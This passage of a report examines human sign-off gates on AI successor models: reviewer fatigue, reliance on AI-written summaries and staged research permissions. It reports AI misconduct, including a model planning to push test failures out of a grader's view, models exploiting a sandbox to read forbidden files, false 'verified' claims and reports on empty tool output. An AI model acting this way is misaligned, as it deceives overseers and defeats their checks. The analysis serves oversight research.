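If *b* is 20% and *t* is 10%, *L* has to be more than 50 times *K* for the reviewer to gain by refusing. The company suffers the harm whether or not anyone traces it, so it should want a refusal once the harm is more than five times the cost of the delay. A reviewer who is neither lazy nor dishonest can therefore approve successors that the company would be better off refusing.

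### When AI writes more code than people can read

The most detailed record of review under this kind of load comes from an ordinary software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of code changes adopted per engineer each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 changes proposed there by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, each active developer was proposing 2.09 times as many changes as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. Total changes had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

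| Share of proposed changes | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Adopted | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and approved the extra work without comment.

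Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and He and colleagues regard the adoption rate as essentially flat. Reviewers were evidently still scrutinizing at least some AI-written code. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to adoption.

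These measures are weak evidence of the catch rate, however. The adoption rate partly measures how lenient reviewers are, since a team that approved everything would have a very high rate. Staff undo a change only if somebody notices a fault and thinks the change is worth undoing, so the figure for undone changes leaves out faults that nobody has found and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. A backdoor that an older model had hidden in its successor's training code would affect neither number. Silent approval is also ambiguous, because a reviewer may read every line and have nothing to say.

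Bodkin and colleagues found that review also became less detailed in open-source AI projects. Across 224 organisations, they compared early 2024, before coding agents were in general use, with the nine months to June 2026. People other than the author still reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use, as they had in 2024. But in the changes that people reviewed, comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 level, and to 36% where there were signs of AI use.

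Meanwhile, the median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying that by 0.36 or 0.46 gives 1.0 or 1.3, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments in total as before, or slightly more. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups of changes. AI-written code may also be wordier, or contain fewer of the small slips that attract comments. The researchers could detect AI use in only 17% of changes, so the rest must include a good deal of AI-written code too.

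Unlike those two studies, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) follows individual reviewers to see whether they become less careful with practice. It covers 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents in open-source projects. Between the earlier and later half of each person's record, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's first and last reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

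Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this better than justified trust does, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a review that asks for changes has to say what is wrong, so anyone who approves more will tend to comment less, however carefully they read. The agents also received updates during the period, and better code needs fewer comments. The researchers had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they cannot rule out that reviewers were responding sensibly to improving agents.

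### Approving an agent's requests

Distinguishing habit from justified trust requires showing reviewers known faults. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask the user's permission before running many commands. Users approve 97% of these requests. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

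Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, that decline lets through about one more dangerous command per 8,000 requests. The overall approval rate would stay at 97%, so nobody could detect the decline from that rate.

Anthropic had an interest in people doing badly, because it used the result to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Still, the drop within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit, since a clearly dangerous command is just as dangerous after 50 harmless ones.

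*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who knew of none. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and heavy users may hear of more incidents, but awareness of the danger was not enough to make people careful. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, offers a likely reason, suggesting that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

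Some requests also give people too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises everything in the script. An executive who approves a successor model based on a one-page recommendation could be in a similar position.

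Signing off on a successor is a much bigger decision than granting a permission request, and reviewers at a gate would face far fewer decisions. The figures are most relevant to companies that would require human approval for every snapshot, permission or change of tools. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those users will have changed their minds, but people seem to think harder about a few substantial questions than about a stream of small ones.

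### What happened at older gates

Drug regulators have worked to deadlines for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. No law forces the agency to meet the deadline, and a company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it.

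Even so, drug approvals pile up just before the deadlines, and Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that drugs approved then have more safety problems later, including withdrawals and severe warnings. Carpenter had earlier estimated that these drugs were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn as those approved in the months after the deadline, according to Harvard News Office (2008).

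Drugs approved after the deadline had taken even longer to review than those approved just before it, yet they did better. This counts against the explanation that drugs approved close to the deadline did worse because they were harder to review. The FDA may have let the deadline pass mainly when it had found a problem it could fix, in which case the extra time served the purpose of the review. FDA review resembles a sign-off gate in that expert reviewers can refuse approval and the target date does not bind them. The comparison is weaker for what happens after a mistake, because a regulator can withdraw a drug, but a company that withdraws a successor model still has to deal with the code and data that model contributed to the next one.

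The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows how pressure can affect a single approval. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against it because cold weather might stop the rubber seals in the rocket joints from working. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately and approved the launch. A joint failed the next day, and all seven astronauts died. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that Thiokol's managers had overridden their engineers to accommodate a major customer. Earlier flights had returned safely with damaged seals, which had made the damage seem tolerable.

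Thiokol's engineers testified after the Challenger disaster that they had felt obliged to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe. The burden of proof can reverse in the same way at a sign-off gate if reviewers need conclusive evidence of misalignment before they may delay a model's launch. Thiokol's engineers had at least identified the right danger and warned of it, whereas reviewers of a successor model may not have had time to run the tests that might reveal one.

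The Boeing 737 MAX case mainly shows why it matters who employs the reviewers. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work. Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model. Two MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A congressional investigation found conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who acted for the regulator, and cases in which they had not passed on important information. AI companies go further, since their staff review successor models on the company's behalf rather than a regulator's. The investigation does not show how often delegated review fails, because it started from two crashes.

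In 1996, Mosier and colleagues studied students and airline pilots using automated aids in simulated flights, and found that those who felt accountable showed less automation bias. Feeling accountable may not have been the cause, because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. A simulated flight also gives people instruments to check the automation against, whereas people reviewing a successor model often have no independent measurement to check against.

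### Why faster research puts more pressure on the gate

Even with the same reviewers and the same tests, a gate will look more expensive as AI research speeds up. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI development as a loop. A more capable AI makes research more productive, and after a delay τ this leads to a more capable successor. Each trip round the loop multiplies a small improvement by

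*R* = χ*a*/σ.

Here *a* is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that remains after testing, integration and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one generation to the next if *R* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

When research is otherwise very fast, the delay sets the pace. An improvement then grows by a factor of *R* in each period τ. If it grows at a rate λ, this means that e^(λτ) = *R*, so

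λ = ln *R* / τ.

Burtsev does not discuss sign-off gates, but in the model a review of length *g* would lengthen the delay from τ to τ + *g* and so multiply the growth rate by τ/(τ + *g*). If a generation takes six months, a one-month review slows growth by a seventh. If AI has cut the rest of the cycle to one month, the same review halves the growth rate. The formula assumes that the company cannot do other work on the next generation during the review, and nobody has yet measured the quantities in the model. Still, a review of fixed length slows growth more as the rest of the cycle gets shorter. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

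A gate that only delays successors does not change whether *R* is above 1, so it slows self-amplifying improvement without preventing it. Reviewers can also lower χ, and with it *R*, by refusing some successors or restricting what they may do. A rubber-stamp review does neither, so it only adds delay. Once managers realise this, they have a good argument for shortening the review, which makes it even less likely to find anything.

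### Keeping approval from becoming automatic

Nobody appears to have tested remedies for this at a gate between AI models. The most direct would be to limit the number of successors to what reviewers can examine. In the example with 400 snapshots, the company would have to submit only 100, quadruple its reviewers, or openly decide which snapshots need no human review. A snapshot that staff know is unreviewed is safer than one with a meaningless approval, because they know not to rely on it. For code, He and colleagues recommend an equivalent remedy, which is to set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output.

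Under refusal by default, a successor model waits until the reviewers finish, which puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to go ahead. This rule is not enough on its own. The FDA already keeps drugs off the market while it reviews them, and its approvals still bunched before the deadline.

Removing the fixed date would address the bunching more directly, but a review with no end date invites endless requests for one more test, and managers will have an unofficial date in mind anyway. A better rule would set a minimum review period that starts when reviewers receive the final snapshot and the full training records. If the successor is late, the review would then end later rather than being cut short. The company should also avoid announcing a launch date or booking computing time for the successor's research before the decision, because each commitment makes refusal harder.

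Planting faults in the review material is the most promising remedy, because it measures the catch rate, the share of faults that reviewers find. Building a faulty successor for each trial would be expensive, but a company could slip altered transcripts, data samples or test reports into the files reviewers receive. Knowing that some faults are planted also gives reviewers a reason to keep looking. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 36% to 81%, which is wide but enough to distinguish a 60% catch rate from a 15% one. Somebody outside the review team has to keep a secure list of the planted faults so that none ends up in a real successor, and the faults must not be so obvious that reviewers learn to recognize them as planted.

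Published refusal rates would be useful mainly alongside the number of successors submitted, the hours reviewers spent on each and the share of planted faults they caught. A refusal rate near zero could mean that the successors were excellent or that the reviewers were inattentive. A company under pressure to refuse more could also submit a few hopeless snapshots for reviewers to turn down. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, suggests measuring how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. A company could use planted faults to measure this too.

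A separate career line reduces *K*, what the reviewer personally stands to lose, if her pay, promotion and share options do not depend on the launch and the research managers she may disappoint have no say over them. Bodkin and colleagues warn that internal auditors may face pressure to suppress bad findings to keep a release on schedule. A separate reporting line would let them answer to someone else, but it could also isolate them from the people who know the successor best. Simply punishing reviewers for wrong approvals would make refusing everything the safe choice, so the company should instead hold them accountable for whether they carried out the examination and reported honestly what they had no time to check.

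For reviewers who approve many small changes, Yu and colleagues suggest rotating the work and having a second person inspect long unbroken runs of approvals. Rotation gives each reviewer less time to form a habit, but it also takes away the familiarity that helps them notice changes. Inspecting long runs preserves that familiarity, but a reviewer who knows the rule can easily avoid inspection by raising a trivial objection to break the run.

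## What happens when reviewers rely on summaries written by AI?

A reviewer with one day to decide cannot read several hundred thousand transcripts, so she reads a summary. At Anthropic, the previous model has often summarised its successor's training. If the summary leaves out the one session that mattered to her decision, she will sign off as confidently as if that session had never happened.

### From raw evidence to a signature

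Anthropic describes most of this path in its card for Claude Opus 4.8, a model it released in May 2026.

| Stage | What happens | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Staff collect several hundred thousand training transcripts, about 2,600 audit sessions and records of internal use | Claude models play the user and the tools in the audit |
| Summaries | Each training transcript gets a short account | Opus 4.7 writes it |
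| Scores | Each item gets a rating for worrying behaviour | Opus 4.7 rates the training summaries; Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 score the audit |
| Charts | Software averages the scores | The scores come from AI |
| Draft report | Experts document their findings and colleagues comment | Mythos Preview checks a near-final draft |
| Decision | The responsible scaling officer judges how the model changes the company's risk assessment | None disclosed |

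The training summaries come from recursive summarisation, in which a tool summarises parts of a long text and then summarises those summaries. Opus 4.7 rated each finished summary without rating the transcript. If a summary omitted an attempt to open a forbidden file, the rating could not reflect that attempt, and nobody would have a particular reason to check the transcript.

A finding reaches the person who signs only if it is kept at every stage. If a serious finding has a 90% chance of being kept at each of five stages, it has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of reaching that person.

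AI is also used to select the evidence. For Opus 4.8, an automated screening tool picked 23 real sessions that offered a good opportunity to undermine Anthropic, and the company turned them into test scenarios. People could not have read every session, but opportunities the tool missed never became tests. Anthropic had gone further with Claude Opus 4.6. It disclosed in that model's card that staff, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own measurements.

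Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its research is also based on AI ratings. Bodkin and colleagues report that, by the same index, Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work. A company could use such an index to decide when a gate applies, but if the ratings were wrong, it would apply the gate too early or too late. For example, the models might overrate AI's part because logs fully record an agent's work but not a researcher's thinking.

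### Staff who no longer read the code

Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code, as saying that researchers increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world" and are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of research that models drive.

Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the pseudonym roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra, the company's flagship model, to read what the first produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

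Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described something similar at Anthropic. He put the company on the third step of his scale of AI adoption, where automatic reviews check the agents' work and people intervene only in exceptional cases. He said it was pushing towards the fourth.

These are individuals' remarks, and people who build AI may exaggerate how much of their work they have handed over to it. But if roon's account is typical, the effects go beyond code review. A reviewer at a gate might ask the research team why the successor's reward function changed and get an answer that one copy of a model wrote about another copy's work. The team could pass on that answer in good faith without anyone having checked it.

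### Omission, overstatement, shared error and slanting

Even an honest summary can mislead, because it has to leave things out. AI models have also omitted things they should have reported, such as flaws in code they had just written. Anthropic's tests suggest that this is improving. In coding sessions, Opus 4.8 reported dishonestly on its own work about a fifth as often as Mythos Preview did. In a separate test, it was the first Claude model that never passed on flawed results without comment.

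Overstatement by models is also well documented. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* goes through several Mythos Preview failures that Anthropic published. In one, the model marked claims as verified in the live system when it had not verified them. In another, a tool returned nothing and the model wrote an elaborate report anyway. A reviewer who saw only that report could not have known the tool output was empty.

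People overstate AI's contributions too. When Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, several claims circulated that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had not made a discovery but had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

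Three days after publishing its risk update on the same model, Anthropic clarified that in testing it had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. Nothing indicates that AI wrote the original wording, but an executive who relied on it might have believed that the company had tested its main safeguard more thoroughly than it had.

A shared error occurs when the author of a summary and its checker overlook the same thing. Suppose each misses a share *m* of serious faults, and write ρ for the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss a given fault is

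*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

If two checks each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, 4% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both, so the second check catches less than half of the faults that the first missed.

One recent case looks like a blind spot that lasted for more than one model. An outside partner caught Claude Fable 5.1 using a weakness in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach, then found that Fable 5 had used the same weakness. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity but acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught both this incident and its models' earlier intrusions during cybersecurity evaluations. This does not prove that the AI judges shared a blind spot, since the internal tests may never have given a model the chance to use such a weakness.

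The most dangerous fault at a gate would be deliberate slanting, where an older model might describe its successor's training selectively to get the successor approved. There is no public case of this. The nearest is an incident in Anthropic's internal use of Opus 4.8. The model was working on a coding task, and an AI grader was meant to keep it from stopping while tests were still failing. The grader could see only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind the grader's message, decided that the grader was wrong, and planned to stop writing the word "failed" and generate enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view.

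Opus 4.8 was apparently trying to finish its task, and Anthropic describes such behaviour as very rare. But the method would work equally well on a summariser that reads only part of a long record. Reviewers should check how much of each transcript the summariser received, and whether the model under review could have had that information.

### Having one Claude model check the report on another

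In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section of the card for Claude Opus 4.7. It asked the model to check whether the draft accurately summarised the company's internal investigations, and to look for material misrepresentations and missing concerns. It also gave the model access to relevant internal Slack discussions. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7*, a commentary on the card, quotes the exchange.

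Mythos Preview's assessment described the section as a fair summary that disclosed the three issues staff had worried about most, but found some of the summary points at the top milder than the detailed findings below them. It also noted that the authors had worked under time pressure and wanted more time to explain the results on evaluation awareness, and that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. Anthropic published the assessment and broadly agreed with it, according to allthings.how.

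An executive who reads only the summary points of a safety report will get a milder version than the details give. A model that can compare those points with the details in minutes can warn her about the difference.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Opus 4.8 and reports that this time Mythos Preview could read many internal Slack channels, including the vast majority of the discussion about the assessment. It could also use subagents, helper models that each examine one part of a question. Mythos Preview found no false statements and no sign that anyone had left something out in bad faith.

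Mythos Preview suggested three changes to the draft. The draft concluded that Opus 4.8's growing habit of speculating about graders had not affected its outward behaviour, and Mythos Preview wanted the draft to acknowledge more clearly that no test looked specifically for a model gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of gaming. Mythos Preview also asked for a clearer link between two pieces of evidence that Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. Finally, it asked for confirmation that one claim about late training held for the released snapshot.

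Such a review can easily become a copy of an earlier one. Unless Anthropic told it not to, Mythos Preview looked up its own review of the Opus 4.7 section and produced a very similar one. Staff noticed and added an instruction to avoid earlier reviews. If they hadn't noticed, the second verdict would have looked like new evidence.

thezvi points out that Anthropic asked Mythos Preview whether the draft matched the company's internal view, not whether that view was right. If every researcher had missed a fault, Slack would contain no trace of it, and a perfect comparison would still find the draft accurate. The prompt also didn't strike him as full permission for the model to speak its mind. For Opus 4.8 there was a further problem, because Mythos Preview had run and scored part of the audit that the draft described. It was partly checking a report on its own work.

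Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, defended the method in a comment that thezvi quotes. Outsiders cannot read Anthropic's Slack, and the company has reasons to judge itself kindly. Thomas finds it easier to trust that a company did not lie about a model's answer than to trust the company's judgement on a messy question. This is a fair point about honesty, but it means the review is more valuable to the public than to the people who sign off, who can read Slack themselves and need to know whether the successor is safe.

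Buck Shlegeris proposed making the summary unreasonable to various degrees and checking whether the verdict changes. Suppose one draft in ten is seriously misleading and the model approves 95% of the honest ones. If it also approves 60% of the misleading ones, its approval lowers the chance that a draft is misleading only from 10% to 6.6%. If it approves just 10% of them, the chance falls to 1.2%. A company could measure how often the model approves misleading drafts in an afternoon, by deleting a major concern from one copy of a draft and softening a number in another. Anthropic has not published such a test, although the review had become routine by September. Anthropic used Mythos 5 to review the assessment of its successor, Mythos 5.1.

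### What experiments have found

In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models stated the results more broadly than the originals did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

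At a gate, the same habit could turn "We saw no deception in 300 simulated sessions with an early snapshot" into "the model does not deceive". The short version leaves out the number of sessions, the simulation and the early snapshot, which a reviewer needs to judge the claim. The models in the study are old by now and current ones may do better, but the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones.

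Also in 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues examined shared errors in more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some of this agreement would arise by chance because the questions were multiple choice. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a second opinion from another developer's model may therefore be less independent than it looks.

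Anthropic tests models for favouritism by labelling some transcripts as Claude's. Mythos Preview showed almost no bias in this test. The smaller Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card. More recently, Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to grade transcripts labelled as Claude's slightly more leniently.

thezvi considers this test obsolete because the models can recognise Claude's writing whatever the label says. He would give the grader real transcripts from Claude and from other models, then compare its scores with those of a different judge. That would be a better test of favouritism, though it would not reveal a fault that both judges fail to notice.

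AI can also help people find faults. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to critique summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. The critiques helped even with summaries that people had written to be misleading. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI did something similar for computer code and found that people preferred a model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. The model sometimes invented bugs, but a person working with it reported fewer invented bugs than the model did alone.

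In both experiments, people could check a critique against the text or code. A reviewer who receives a critique of a summary without the transcripts behind it cannot check it this way. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models can detect flaws they do not mention, so a short list of objections is weak evidence that a summary has few faults.

### Safeguards for summaries

Reading a random sample of raw transcripts is the simplest safeguard, because no model chooses what the reviewer sees. How many she must read depends heavily on what she is looking for. The table uses the sampling formula from behavioural testing and assumes 15 minutes per transcript, which is optimistic for long agent sessions.

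| What the reviewer hopes to see at least once | Share of items | Items for a 95% chance | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary that omits something important | 5% | 59 | 15 hours |
| A summary that omits something important | 1% | 299 | 75 hours |
| A transcript in which the model speculates about satisfying a grader | 0.1% | 2,995 | about 750 hours |

The last rate is roughly what Anthropic found in the training of Opus 4.8, where the model sometimes speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Automated screening found this behaviour, which random reading alone would probably have missed, since the company's entire alignment assessment of the model used just over a hundred hours of expert time.

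Reviewers should therefore use the summariser to look for rare misconduct, and read a random sample of transcripts to check the summariser. Two people could compare 59 randomly chosen summaries with their transcripts in a day. If they found no important omission, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the summaries had one. But omissions may be more common in summaries of the transcripts that matter, such as very long ones or ones in which the model hid something. Reviewers should draw extra samples from those, and include transcripts that the summariser rated as harmless.

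Using a summariser from another developer would keep the successor's model family out of at least one stage. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it would catch some additional faults, but fewer than its separate origin would imply. The company would also have to show training transcripts to a competitor's model. It could avoid that by running a model with public weights on its own computers, although such a model may be worse at interpreting them.

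Reviewers could also commission two summaries, one arguing for approval and one against, in a simple form of debate between AI systems. Reviewers who see only a recommendation to go ahead have to think of the objections themselves, and under time pressure they may not. Each claim in the summaries should cite a particular transcript, so that reviewers can settle a disagreement by reading a few pages. The method fails if both summaries rest on the same incomplete set of transcripts. It could also make a sound successor look controversial, because one model has to argue against it however strong the evidence in its favor.

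Listing what a summary leaves out takes little effort, and a company can do much of it without AI. Ordinary software can count the transcripts that nobody sampled, the sessions that crashed and the parts that were too long for the summariser to read. If 4% of sessions crashed and nearly all of those were long, a reviewer would know to ask about the long sessions. Only omissions that ordinary software can't count, such as a researcher's doubts that were left out of the draft, need a person or a model to find them. Mythos Preview's comments on the two Opus drafts mostly pointed out omissions of this kind.

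The decision-maker could also check the summary by speaking directly to the researchers who collected the evidence. Before signing, she could ask each of them what worried them most and see whether it appears in the summary. This takes an hour or two and bypasses every AI-written stage except those that shaped the researchers' own view of the evidence.

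## Can a successor be given research work in stages?

A company can use staged approval to give a successor its predecessor's research work step by step, with each step depending on the successor's record in the previous one. After the first approval, the person who signs can look at the successor's real work before approving each further step.

Epoch AI and OpenAI have published scales that resemble the steps of such a scheme, but neither scale grants a model permission to do anything.

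### What the published scales measure

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates AI's part in a research task from 0 (not used) to 5 (autonomous). At level 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of the work and reviews everything. At level 3, it does large pieces under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" while a person supervises. Anthropic's 26% figure is based on level 4. Epoch AI applied the scale to more than sixty tasks, such as watching over a training run, and calls its ratings quite subjective.

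Anthropic bases its automation index on this scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined Slack messages and other work records and found no area of its research at level 5. At that level, an AI system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without a person.

The levels describe how people and AI divide the work. A rating of 2 may mean that the model cannot do more, or that staff do not trust it to. A rating of 4 on one task does not give the model permission to do any part of the next task. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its automation figures would trigger limits.

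A company could use the scale to set permissions by choosing a maximum level for each task. It might let Claude lead the monitoring of a training run but only assist with the filter for the next model's training data. Epoch AI's long task list would help define these permissions, because permission to do "research" is too broad.

OpenAI's scale has two steps, the "research intern" it says it now has and the "automated AI researcher" it wants by March 2028. Both steps are levels of capability. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher could set its own research questions. The intern still needs help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and that very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*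 describes the intern as a layer of workers around human researchers, who decide what needs doing and give the agents bounded pieces of it.

OpenAI set both dates in autumn 2025, when The Information reported them as a prediction by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. A date is a sensible target for engineers but a poor condition for promoting a model to the next stage, because nobody could know in 2025 how a model would behave in 2028. Even if a system can choose research questions by then, OpenAI will still have to decide whether to allow it to do so.

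### A ladder of research duties

The ladder below illustrates how a company could write such permissions down. It is not any company's policy.

| Rung | What the successor may do | Evidence for moving up | Event that moves it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read and suggest | Read selected code and results, and propose changes that people carry out | Suggestions that hold up when people check them | An attempt to reach closed files, or a suggestion that conceals a known flaw |
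| 2. Bounded experiments | Run code in an isolated environment, on copies of data, with a fixed computing budget | Thousands of checked tasks without a serious failure, and honest reports of experiments that failed | Getting round a restriction, or misreporting a result |
| 3. Supervised projects | Work for days or weeks on a question a person chose, and submit code that people review before use | Results that other people reproduced, and proof from planted faults that reviewers would notice sabotage | An unauthorised change, or accepted work that nobody can explain |
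| 4. Research directions | Choose questions within an approved area and divide a computing budget among them | Choices that outside researchers find sound, with reasons that match the logs | Moving resources away from oversight, or hiding the reason for a choice |
| 5. Training models | Design and start training runs that could produce a successor | None, since this is the top rung | Any undisclosed influence on the new model |

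A minor failure might move the successor down one rung. After a serious one, such as tampering with a grader, the company should suspend all of the successor's research work until staff understand the cause. Staff would also have to recheck the work it did on its current rung, because the fault may have existed before the incident. Even if the successor is on the top rung, each model it trains would have to pass its own sign-off gate.

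Models are not yet capable enough for the top rung. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, in a post reprinted by ETV Bharat, summarises METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Companies therefore have some time to write the rule for rung 5 before they need it.

A company could also decide never to go that far. The Decoder describes a possible future, outlined by Anthropic, in which AI keeps making research more efficient but people still control the direction of that research, so a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. That would roughly mean stopping at rung 3.

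### Asking for approval between promotions

Even in an early stage, a successor will sometimes face a decision that its supervisors did not foresee. To handle such decisions, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023) that developers train models to ask a person for approval before any consequential action, such as making a very large payment or firing someone. He called this a leash, but admitted that the name was slightly wrong because the model itself would enforce the limit.

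To approve an action, a person would have to understand the reasons for it and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "OK". The model might have to teach her the background and even quiz her. Schulman thought developers could start on this at once, since an assistant that asks before spending money or handing over a password also protects its user from fraud.

He called the idea deeply flawed. He said companies would be under pressure to drop the restrictions because they slow work down. He was more worried that regulators, once involved, would be pressured to stop AI from doing work it ought to do. He compared this to New York's subway trains, which he said still have conductors because their union lobbied for them.

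Research between model generations raises a further problem. The model would decide which of its actions were consequential and write both the lesson and the quiz, so a misaligned model could leave out the one fact that mattered. The company would need separate software to withhold the credentials for certain actions until a person approved them, and someone other than the model to write the questions.

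The staff time needed depends on which decisions the company requires people to approve. According to Mint, Anthropic's monitoring covered more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. If one in a million had needed an hour of explanation, the approvals would have taken about 1,000 hours, or the working time of six people for the month. At one in 10,000, they would have needed more than 600 people. Schulman's rule is practical for starting a training run or changing a reward function, but not for each experiment.

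### Why real work is a better test

Staged approval gives reviewers evidence that tests before deployment cannot provide. Monitored use of Claude Mythos Preview exposed faults that its 24-hour review had missed. Similarly, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of the long-running model the company later withdrew from its staff revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured.

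Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. In effect, it moved the model back to an early stage. The company found that when the model did better on the new tests, it also behaved more safely in real use. A company can reuse such tests on the next successor, even before that successor has a record of its own.

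Early errors also do less damage. If a successor fails seriously in 1% of its tasks, the first failure will come after about 100 tasks on average. On rung 2, the company might lose a few days' work in an isolated environment. On rung 5, the same failure could affect the next model's weights before anyone noticed.

### Why a clean record can mislead

A successor that behaves well on small tasks may not behave well on large ones. Suppose it has one serious failure per 1,000 hours of work. A one-hour experiment then has a 0.1% chance of going seriously wrong, but a 100-hour project has a 9.5% chance. This assumes a constant hourly rate, which is optimistic because long projects bring more obstacles and wider access. OpenAI observed that a long-running model's persistence gives it more opportunities for unwanted actions.

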